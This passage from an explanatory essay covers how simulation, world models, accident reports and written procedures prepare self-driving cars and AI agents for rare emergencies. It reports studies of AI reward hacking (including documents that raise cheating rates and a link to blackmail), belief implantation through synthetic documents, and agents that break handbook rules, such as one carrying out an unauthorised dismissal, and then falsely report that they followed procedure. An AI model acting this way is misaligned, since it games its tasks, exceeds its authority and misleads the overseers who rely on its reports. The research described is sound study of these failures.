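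At each training step, the program averages the parameter changes computed from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng divide the examples into critical ones, which show how to be safer, and ordinary ones, whose effects on safety average out to zero but don't cancel exactly in any one batch. If one example in a million is critical, a batch of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing none, so nearly every update is noise with respect to safety.

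Liu and Feng also calculate the effect of the noise. Let *p* be the share of critical examples, and assume that ordinary and critical examples produce equally large changes to the model. Leaving out the ordinary examples then cuts the variance of the average change by a factor of at least 1/*p*. Since this variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, a developer would need about a million times less driving to estimate the right change equally well if one example in a million were critical.

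The assumption is most plausible early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. A model that already drives well makes only small errors on ordinary roads, so those examples change the parameters less and the penalty shrinks, though it doesn't disappear.

The obvious remedy is to train mainly on critical events, but someone has to decide which events are critical. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough. The learner also needs near misses, in which the car's response worked, because it has to compare penalized actions with rewarded ones. Even in a recording of a crash, the minutes before anything went wrong may be useless for training. Too much training on critical events can also make a car overcautious. If it predicts that every cyclist is about to swerve, it will keep braking needlessly, which annoys passengers and can cause rear-end collisions.

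### Where the rare events come from

Engineers can start with a recorded drive and change it, for example by moving a parked car, adding a pedestrian, or sending an oncoming driver over the centre line. The street, the light and most of the traffic are real, so the simulator has less to get wrong. Other people's recordings can help too. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a model that generates matching side and rear views from a car's front-camera video, so that a single-camera clip of a rare event can be used to train a car with several cameras.

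Engineers can have software search for the changes that make the car fail, instead of choosing them by hand. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a continuous measure of danger, such as the shortest time to a collision during the run, instead of asking only whether the car behaved correctly. If the car comes within one second of a crash in one version and never closer than five seconds in another, the software tries more versions like the first.

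An unrestricted search will find crashes that nobody could avoid, such as a truck that swerves into the car from a metre away, and the driving model can't learn much from those. The program STRIVE deals with this by producing two paths for each scene, one that sends another road user into conflict with the car and one that avoids the collision. *VILTA* (2026) puts the adversary inside the training loop, where a model that handles both images and language keeps creating harder situations as the driving model improves. It reports safer driving on rare events. But steering a generator towards danger can produce scenes that break the laws of physics or show people behaving as nobody would, as the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns, and a car can get better at handling such scenes without getting any safer.

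Both methods rearrange elements that someone has already recorded or programmed. Developers increasingly use world models to generate entire scenes for events that no car in the fleet has encountered.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced its world model, adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates realistic scenes a user can move around in. Most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own road data. Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo's model can simulate things its cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road, a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus*, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

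Waymo's cars carry lidar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, so Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar data along with camera images of the same scene. The cars also use radar, which matters most in heavy rain, fog and dust that block the other sensors, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

Engineers can steer the simulation in three ways:

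- **Driving actions.** They give the car a different route or speed from the one it took on a recorded drive, to see what would have happened. An older method, which rebuilds a scene from the recorded images, breaks down when the new route strays too far from what the cameras saw.
- **Scene layout.** They place other road users, decide how those will behave, and change the road or the traffic lights.
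- **Language.** They type a description of the weather, the time of day or an entire scene.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic method because it starts from real footage. A lighter version of the model runs longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow street, with much less computation.

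All of this shows which scenes the model can generate, but not whether training on them makes a car drive better. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement also leaves out how often Waymo uses the model to train the Driver and how often only to test it.

Waymo's record on the road can't settle this. The company says its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Even if that holds up, it reflects the sensors, the maps and over 100 million miles of driving as well as the simulation. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that at the end of April, less than three months after showing the flooded cul-de-sac, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,791 cars. On faster roads, their software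 could slow down for standing water and then drive into it, and one car had entered an impassable road in San Antonio. Nobody outside the company knows whether the Driver had practised on simulated floods, so the recall doesn't show that such practice fails. It suggests only that a company can be able to simulate an emergency without having prepared its cars for it.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after the cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, which are far more common than floods. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which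 caused a collision or injury. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Construction zones are easy to think of, and Waymo must have many recordings of them, so the failures can't be explained only by a lack of imagination or data.

### Randomised practice and the robot hand

Every simulator is inaccurate in some way. Robotics researchers have a useful method for dealing with this, called domain randomisation. They train the robot in thousands of simulations, each inaccurate in a different way, rather than trying to make one simulation as accurate as possible.

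In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, trained a network to locate objects. They trained it only on crude simulated pictures with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions, yet it could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The next year, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to requested positions. The simulation randomly changed the block's size and weight, the friction, the strength of the motors and the delay before each movement took effect. After about 100 simulated years of practice, the real hand typically managed 13 turns in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. With a network trained without this variation, it typically managed none.

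Varied practice helps a network because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated block always has the same slipperiness, the network can settle on finger movements that work only at that slipperiness. If the slipperiness varies, those movements fail too often, and the network learns more robust ones instead. The real block is then another variation, provided that its properties fall within the practised range. The hand's network also had a short-term memory, so it could adjust to how a particular block moved. The pilots in the Delft experiment also did better after unpredictable practice, though probably for a different reason, since they had to work out what each failure was.

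In 2019 OpenAI had the hand manipulate a Rubik's cube, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. This time software automatically widened the range of random variation in the simulation whenever the network was performing well. The hand completed the hardest scrambles in only two of ten attempts. But it could keep going when researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe, though its training had included none of these.

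That is some of the better evidence that practice in simulation can prepare a machine for disturbances nobody simulated. But the disturbances were mild, and dropping the cube was harmless. The variation also lengthened training, since the network reached similar skill in about three simulated years without it. Robotics companies still use the approach. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes turning one physical task into many controllable simulated copies. For cars, the weakness is that engineers have to choose what to vary, and a car that has practised in every strength of rain won't necessarily recognise that the road ahead is under a metre of water.

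### Does simulated practice help with real rare events?

One experiment from July 2026 measured the effect on a rare sight, a truck carrying large trees. From behind, branches hide almost the whole truck, so it doesn't look like a vehicle. *M4World* (2026) reports that fewer than five clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving showed one. The researchers adapted their world model on those few clips, mixed half and half with ordinary driving so that it wouldn't lose its other abilities. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of such trucks in varied scenes and added them to 50,000 real clips to train a detector:

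| Training data for the detector | Tree-carrying trucks found | Score on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The improvement is very large, and it came without making performance on ordinary roads worse. But the test set contained only 99 labelled views, which probably show the same few trucks many times. The test also measured only whether the software detected the truck, not how much room the car would leave for falling branches.

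*OpenLongTail* measured driving performance. It took recordings of rare events, used its own model to generate the missing camera views, and trained a driving model further on the result. The driving model was then tested on 53 rare events in a simulator where its actions changed what happened next. The further training raised its average score from 0.534 to 0.748, and the trained model had no collisions. Training on real footage from all the cameras gave 0.764, so the generated views provided about 93% of the improvement. This suggests that generated views can stand in for extra cameras. The events were real, so the result is weaker evidence for training on invented ones, and both the training and the test took place on a computer.

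In a third experiment, which was closer to real driving, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed its path on a wheeled cart, sometimes from behind a parked car. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) compares how well two world models chose between driving on and braking. Each model generated a short video predicting the outcome of each option, and a scoring rule picked the better one. One model, Vista, had learned almost entirely from uneventful driving. The researchers had trained the other on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and real crash videos.

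Before the dummy moved, Vista correctly chose to drive on in all 30 frames, and the crash-trained model did so in 27. Its three mistakes each came in the last frame before the dummy set off, when braking was a little early but not unreasonable. Once the dummy was crossing, the crash-trained model chose to brake in all 30 frames, and Vista in only 9. However, a human drove the van throughout, and the models only judged recorded frames afterwards. The test consisted of six runs with one dummy, and the researchers defined the right answer as whatever the human had done.

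No car that had practised in simulation faced a real emergency on its own in these three experiments. Together, the experiments make it likely that generated examples help a system recognise rare things and choose better in the situations they cover. It is still unclear how much this reduces crashes. Measuring that directly would require data from many real emergencies, which a company with a large fleet is best placed to collect. It could give the extra simulated training to half its cars and compare how the two halves handle the next thousand near misses.

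### When the simulator gets the emergency wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a world model learns what usually happens. Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond the Norm*, explain that generative models tend to produce typical examples and represent extremes poorly. Driving data adds a further distortion, because safety drivers and luck keep most dangerous moments from becoming crashes. A model trained on these recordings may therefore learn to predict that dangerous moments end well.

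The Wisconsin researchers tested this with 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. They gave each world model a single frame and the path the camera car took, and had it generate the rest of the video. They then watched the generated videos and noted whether a crash occurred. The task was easiest when the frame came from half a second before impact, at which point a car travelling at 50 km/h is about seven metres from the collision.

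| Share of generated videos that showed a crash | Vista | GEM | Crash-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second before a real crash | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Ordinary driving from the same video collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Vista and GEM, another model trained on ordinary driving, generated unrealistic escapes from collisions. In one scene, a van crossed the camera car's path and hit it. Vista made the van vanish, and GEM stopped the camera car, although the researchers had specified that it kept moving. In another, the camera car was closing on the vehicle in front, and GEM made that vehicle accelerate away.

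Some of the gap may come from unfamiliar footage, since the crash-trained model had learned from other dashcam videos in the same collection and the other two apparently hadn't. But the crash-trained model predicted a crash in only 8% of the ordinary dashcam videos, so it wasn't simply predicting one whenever it was shown dashcam footage.

A driving model trained in Vista would learn to keep going when a van pulls out, because the van usually disappears. This would be negative training, as it was for the DC-8 crew whose simulator let them recover from a stall with engine power. It might also be harder to notice, since the videos look realistic and the scores keep rising. A high realism score wouldn't rule out negative training. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%,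 based on how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. A score like that could come almost entirely from ordinary driving, where Vista also does well.

Waymo's model may have less of this problem, because Genie 3 was trained on far more than recordings of careful driving. But Waymo's cars have presumably never scanned a tornado, so nobody can check whether the generated lidar data is right. How much an error would matter depends on the emergency. The car should stop for an elephant in the road even if the simulator gets the texture of the elephant's skin wrong. On a flooded or icy road, the right action depends on the depth of the water or the grip of the tyres, so a simulation that looks convincing but gets the physics wrong could teach the car to drive on.

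Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace the experience of driving with nobody at the wheel, but that experience is hard to rely on for emergencies the fleet has never encountered. The Wisconsin study suggests an easier precaution, which is to train the world model on videos of real crashes and then test whether it reproduces other real crashes when started from the last seconds before them. A model that fails this test isn't ready to train a car.

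## Giving AI systems incident reports and written procedures

Accident reports describe emergencies that really happened, whereas a simulator can get an emergency wrong. Developers could teach language models from the same reports that pilots and doctors read, either by adding them to a model's training text or by showing them to the model while it works. An agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can also write down lessons from its own failures and read them before its next attempt.

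### Reports in the training text

A model trained on much of the public internet has probably processed the story of Air France 447 many times, so it is hard to measure what it learned from any one report. Researchers therefore invent a fact or rule and have one model write thousands of news stories, textbook passages and articles that treat it as true. They then train another model on these documents and test what changed. They call this synthetic document fine-tuning.

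*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models learn a fact better when the documents agree with one another and state it directly. It mattered much less whether the documents looked realistic or their sources seemed credible. If the same holds for accident reports, a model could learn about as much from a careless blog post as from an official investigation.

Models can repeat what they learned this way almost perfectly and still make little use of it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on documents containing false answers. Asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game where the same knowledge should have guided their choices, they chose the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on truthful documents. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses the term "knowing-doing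 gap" for a model's failure to act on knowledge it has.

This is likely because a direct question resembles the training documents, while a decision may share hardly any words with them. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) taught models procedures with steps in a fixed order. The models could recall a procedure before they could reliably apply it in new wording.

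Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether models follow rules they have only read about. They invented a trading world in which a dispatcher assigns crews to voyages under a charter, and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The models learned those five fully. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had never read the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

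A second experiment, with an invented programming language, is more worrying for rare emergencies. As the models practised four of the language's rules, they became less likely to use four others that they had only read about. Similarly, a model trained on common procedures might become less likely to use rare ones that it has only read about.

A few contrary examples can override what a model has read. In another test, Baines and colleagues used 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about the charter would not have revealed the change.

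Documents may also be better at adding a new association than at replacing an old one. A model that learns to reward hack, which means scoring well by a trick instead of doing the task, can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, for example by attempting blackmail. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model defended this view even in debate, but once it learned to reward hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, a connection the model didn't already have, did have the intended effect. If this pattern holds, documents would be a poor way to correct an established wrong response, such as pulling back in a stall.

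Baines and colleagues cite more encouraging work from the AI company Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about a model's intended principles improved its conduct in new situations, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI researchers who found that such effects tend to disappear. AI companies may have better methods than those they publish, so we can't tell from the public experiments how well this could work.

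### Teaching by bad example

Accident reports mostly describe people doing the wrong thing. A trainee pilot reads them as warnings, but a language model might also learn to imitate the mistakes.

For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published by Anthropic in 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one in which Claude often reward hacks and one in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The researchers trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

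| | Before the documents | After "Claude often does it" | After "Claude never does it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about how to get reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about how to get reward, Haiku model | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Descriptions alone made the models cheat more or less often, in line with the behaviour described. The documents about a well-behaved Claude also made models think about reward more often. Hu and colleagues attribute this to passages arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

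The experiment used far more text on one subject than a model would normally see, and two of the other models didn't follow the pattern fully. Realistic further training removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviours and weakened the rest, but some influence may have remained. In another experiment, models trained on the "often" documents showed little focus on reward after further training, then developed much more than other models did when a later exercise rewarded cheating.

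Good examples may have a stronger effect than bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, with about 1% of the text describing AI systems that behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action. A model trained without these documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. Accounts of bad behaviour raised this to 51%, and accounts of good behaviour lowered it to 9%. On questions unrelated to the added documents, the bad accounts made no difference, while the good ones lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. After standard further training, the model trained on bad accounts behaved better than the one with no added documents, perhaps because it is easier to train away behaviour that a model represents clearly.

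Heart surgeons showed roughly the opposite pattern, learning from the deaths of colleagues' patients but not detectably from colleagues' successes. A developer who trains a model on accident reports should therefore probably add an account of someone handling the same event correctly. The account should describe the correct action as something done ("she lowered the nose"), because models can fail to learn negations, as shown in research by Mayne and colleagues that Baines and colleagues cite. A model trained on a report that repeats "the crew did not lower the nose" may learn that the crew did lower it.

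This advice goes beyond the evidence. None of these experiments used real accident reports, and they measured a model's inclinations more than its skill. The documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment also described the model itself. A story about a human crew gives less information about what an AI system will do, so it may influence the model less.

### Reports shown to the model while it works

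Developers can correct or withdraw a report in the prompt without retraining the model. But a prompt can't hold every report. The more than two million reports sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System would total over 600 million words if they averaged 300 words each. Software has to select a few relevant ones, usually by searching for text that matches the current situation. If the model has misjudged the situation, the search will probably return the wrong reports, much as pilots who focused on one cue chose the wrong checklist.

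Research on aviation reports has mostly used models to do a safety analyst's work. *Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing* (2025) has them sort accident narratives by how badly the aircraft was damaged. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) concerns extracting information from reports, and *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) concerns turning reports into hazard scenarios, which could be used for simulator drills. Doing these tasks well doesn't show that a model would handle an emergency well.

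A model can miss hazards in its answers even when its internal activity contains the information needed to detect them. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on patient cases written by physicians, some of which contained a hazard. A simple program that read the model's internal activity ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. These figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a precise measure of the gap. The program's success also doesn't prove that the model could have used the information.

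Letting a model reason before it acts can help a lot. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models called an external tool when a task required one. One large Qwen model judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by about 43 percentage points. In the version trained to reason first, the difference was about 2 points.

It also seems easier to argue a model out of information in its prompt than information it learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model gave up those facts under push-back more readily than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Giving up facts readily is useful when the prompt is wrong, but dangerous when the prompt contains a safety lesson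 and an impatient user insists on ignoring it.

### Notes on an agent's own failures

*DAEDALUS* (2026) shows how an agent can keep such notes. After each attempt, a language model receives the task, a record of what the agent did, the outcome and the current list of lessons. The model keeps the lessons that still look right, edits or deletes the others and adds new ones. The agent gets the revised list at the start of its next attempt. This resembles a debriefing followed by a second run, except that no instructor checks the lessons.

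That explanation is often wrong. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents played long visual puzzles in which a careless move can make a level impossible to finish. After failing, they tried again, some with notes and some with their full history. None of the 126 retries succeeded, and 79% reached exactly the same dead end. All 24 summaries the researchers examined attributed the failure to execution or missing information, such as a click that hadn't registered. None mentioned that the agent had run out of free holes, and 15 recommended continuing with the failed plan.

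A lesson can also be too specific. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) examined 93 failures by agents that control robots. In 41 of them, the agent had replayed positions stored from earlier attempts. On a nut-tightening task, the agent reused stored positions in all 14 successes and all 6 failures, so the notes contained a set of movements but not the conditions under which they would work. On a task that involved placing a pen in a holder, several practice successes had come during a late adjustment. The notes recommended such adjustments, with the caveat that it was unknown whether they had caused the success. The agent then succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests.

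Experience goes out of date too. *Experience Rot* (2026) had agents do a task, changed how their tools worked, and then gave them a similar task, which they completed 46% of the time. When the researchers replaced the agents' own experience with a written history of the earlier task that included reading back the stored result to check it, success rose to 88%. A written history without the check produced 58%. The check helped because the agents copied it. Of those given the history with the check, 84% read back their first change, compared with 30% of those relying on their own experience. So the most useful thing to pass on may be a habit of checking, which can still work after the details have changed.

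Better notes would also separate good decisions from good luck, which Dillon and Tinsley found is difficult for people too. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tells the model that writes the notes not to call a sensible action a mistake just because it turned out badly, or a poor one a success just because it worked. The model can draw lessons from both mistakes and successes in the same attempt. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) recommends storing each lesson with a record of the failure behind it, so that the agent can check the evidence before relying on the lesson.

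All of this requires the agent to survive its first failure. For a rare emergency, useful notes would have to come from simulated failures or from other agents, and a wrong explanation in those notes could spread to every agent that reads them.

### Following a long procedure

A written procedure should be easier to use than an accident report, because someone has already worked out what to do. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents follow written procedures in 65 office tasks at fictional companies. Each agent had email, chat, files and a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and received a short request such as "handle today's unread emails according to the handbook". Every task used a different version of a handbook, so an agent couldn't rely on rules it had seen before. Programs checked an average of 12.7 criteria per task, including whether the agent had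 done anything forbidden.

In July 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of attempts. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 led the rankings published alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark at 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 47.7%. If an agent met each criterion independently, it would need to meet about 95% of the criteria to score 52.3%, and about 99.92% to complete 99% of tasks perfectly.

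Many of the failures involved safeguards. For example, one handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for the required authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead.

In a finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly suspected that a junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. It looked up the staff profiles but confused the analyst with the finance controller in its reasoning, and cleared the expense. In a pharmacy task, laboratory results expired after six months, and the result on file was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, whose name included the date, and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.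 Nearly every failed attempt ended with a similar assurance.

More reasoning helped less here than it did when models simply chose whether to use a tool. It raised some models' scores by two or three points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's. Panavas and colleagues think the handbook's influence fades as the agent takes in other information. Offices differ from emergencies, but an agent in an emergency would also face urgent messages from people without the authority to change the plan.

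Models can also misapply short procedures. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) gave models four numbered rules and told them to apply the first one whose condition held. The models correctly answered 97% to 100% of questions about the relevant facts but often chose the wrong action. Some applied rules out of order, acted on irrelevant facts or took the default action when a rule applied. GPT-6.1 chose the right action 92.8% of the time, and most of its errors came from applying a rule whose condition didn't hold.

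Other tests also suggest that long procedures are difficult for AI models. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested models on manuals of hundreds of pages, including one for assigning codes to medical diagnoses. They concluded that current benchmarks may overestimate how well models reason. Panavas and colleagues (2025) also found low success rates with *SOP-Bench*, which uses industrial procedures written by experts.

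### Checks that help

One promising check is to separate reading the situation from deciding what to do. When *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* gave GPT-6.1 only the established facts, the model chose correctly every time. The accuracy of a smaller model, SimpleJev-27B, rose from 55.1% to 100%. A developer could have one model list the facts the procedure depends on, and a second step choose the action from that list alone. This wouldn't help if the first model got a fact wrong, and it would be harder in an emergency where nobody knows in advance which facts matter.

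Practice with procedures can help a model follow new ones. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) trained a small model to handle regulated debt-collection calls and tested it on a procedure it hadn't practised. The model used 60 of 63 required tools, up from 45 before training, and reached the right outcome in 18 of 21 cases, up from 11. The experiment didn't test a revised version of a familiar procedure, where old habits might get in the way.

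Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules outside the model. Ordinary software could block the model from closing an employee's account, however convincing its reasoning is, until there is a message from one of the two authorised people. Developers can also check what the agent changed instead of relying on its report.

Such blocks work better for rules that should hold in every situation and that software can verify than for the order of steps in an emergency. For example, software that enforced the printed order would have stopped the captain of US Airways 1549 from starting the auxiliary power unit early.

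## What an AI system does when nothing it learned fits

Some emergencies have no procedure, as the crew of United 232 found. An AI system in that position can try to work out what to do, but it will succeed only if its reasoning holds up in situations unlike its training data. It can also fall back to a safe option, if there is one and the system notices that the situation is unfamiliar.

### Cummings's argument

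Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, doubts that learned systems can work it out. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People make sense of the world in two ways. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture from what the senses take in. Top-down reasoning uses expectations to fill the gaps, as when a driver infers where a lane marking runs under snow.
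2. The more uncertain a situation is, the more top-down reasoning it requires. Cummings adds expertise as a fourth level above Rasmussen's skills, rules and knowledge. Stopping at a stop sign is a rule. Recognising one behind a branch takes knowledge, and dealing with several signs that contradict each other takes expert judgement.
3. Machine learning supplies only bottom-up reasoning. A network learns from tens of thousands of pictures which patterns go with which label, but it has no sense of what causes what.
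4. More data won't fix this, because every new sensor and every new condition needs its own examples. Hand-written rules won't fix it either, because they only reach the rule level.
5. AI therefore shouldn't operate safety-critical systems without significant human oversight.

Her evidence for the third step includes an experiment in which four stickers on a stop sign made a vision program read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. She also describes a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that met a lorry reversing slowly towards it. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have done, but it stayed still and they collided. The shuttle couldn't drive in reverse, though, so better reasoning might not have prevented the collision.

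The argument depends mostly on the third step, a claim about what neural networks can do, so later networks could prove it wrong. In 2023, Cummings extended the claim to language models in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, writing that they can't cope with missing information or judge whether their own estimates are good enough.

### Driving models that reason in words

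Some newer driving systems describe the scene in words before acting. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) writes a short explanation of what matters in the scene and then plans a path. Nvidia's researchers report that on difficult cases it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. They also had to train it to keep the path consistent with the explanation, so a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee a sensible manoeuvre.

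Waymo's cars use a model adapted from Google's Gemini for rare, hard-to-interpret scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle next to an open lane. A system that looks only for free space could drive past it, while a model that has learned about fires from text and pictures can favour another route. This weakens Cummings's fourth step, because not all the examples a car needs have to come from driving.

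*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) combines a learned vision system with written rules, an approach Cummings rejected. One rule is that drivers typically stop at a red light. If the camera can't read a signal but the cars facing it have all stopped, a program could infer from this rule that the light is probably red, and drop that conclusion if new information contradicted it. The researchers used such rules to correct a vision system's mistakes in a driving simulator. This is a kind of top-down reasoning, but someone still has to write each rule, so Cummings's objection still largely applies.

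### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The strongest evidence against the third step comes from video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers avoided words, numbers and symbols such as a green light meaning "go". Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

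The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the number of actions a typical successful person took to the number the AI took, so an AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. Later levels count for more. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, meaning it made almost no progress beyond the opening levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the Standard harness. This software, which is the same for every company's model, connects the model to the games and carries forward only the notes the model selects. A second harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. With it, Astra scored 99.9% and took fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

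Some of the earlier failure may therefore have been a failure of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the second harness can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, because Astra didn't use it for that score.

The records of play show something like knowledge-based reasoning. Astra inferred rules, wrote them down in a compact notation, and used them to plan. When researchers let it write programs, it built a simulation of one game and a separate tool that compared its predictions with what happened.

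In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) compared records of AI agents playing games with those of 64 people who thought aloud as they played. Both groups used analogies. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the *Mario* games and dropped the idea when it didn't work, and one AI agent compared a game to peg solitaire. People recognised 4% of a game's mechanisms before seeing them operate, and the AI agents 7% to 11%. People were more likely to describe a mechanism loosely, such as "the enemy follows me", while the agents often recorded exact distances and timings.

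Both groups also corrected most of their wrong beliefs. Liu and colleagues found that the humans later corrected 11 of the 15 mistaken conclusions in their records, and the agents corrected 451 of 593. This is encouraging, because clinging to a wrong explanation caused the most trouble for the crew of Air France 447. But the analysis covered only successful attempts, so it leaves out any player who held on to a wrong idea until the end. An AI model also did most of the labelling, although the researchers' spot checks found few errors.

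These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that learned systems only match patterns. However, it is uncertain how new the games were to Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies' models had been trained on a lot of material resembling its two earlier tests, and a company could train a model on thousands of imitation games. The foundation keeps the scored games private and designed them to differ from the public ones, which reduces the risk that a model has practiced on similar games but can't rule it out.

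### How the games differ from emergencies

An ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't change until the player acts, and thinking time doesn't count against the player. In an emergency, though, an aircraft keeps falling while its pilot thinks, and a car may have less than two seconds to react.

The player can also undo many of the games' actions, so it is reasonable to press a button just to see what it does. The score rewards using fewer actions, which *ARC-AGI-3* argues means less exposure to danger, but it would count an action that destroys an aircraft the same as one that does nothing.

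The most important difference from an emergency is that players know from the start that they don't know the rules. Models received a prompt telling them that they were playing a game and had to win. The surprised pilots in Landman's stall experiment knew how to recover but thought they were doing something else. A system could be very good at learning new rules and still never start learning them, because the situation looks like one it already understands.

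ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Every game also has a solution, but some emergencies don't.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), published six days after the Astra results, Cummings opposes putting language models in control of weapons or inside nuclear reactors. She stresses that a model can answer the same question differently each time, and that people in medicine, transport and defence underestimate how often the answer will be wrong. Her argument applies even if machines can reason, as long as they sometimes fail in ways nobody can predict, and a high average score on puzzles doesn't rule that out. People are unpredictable too, as 20 pilots flying the same stall showed, so comparing them with machines requires failure rates for both, which nobody has for real emergencies.

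### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

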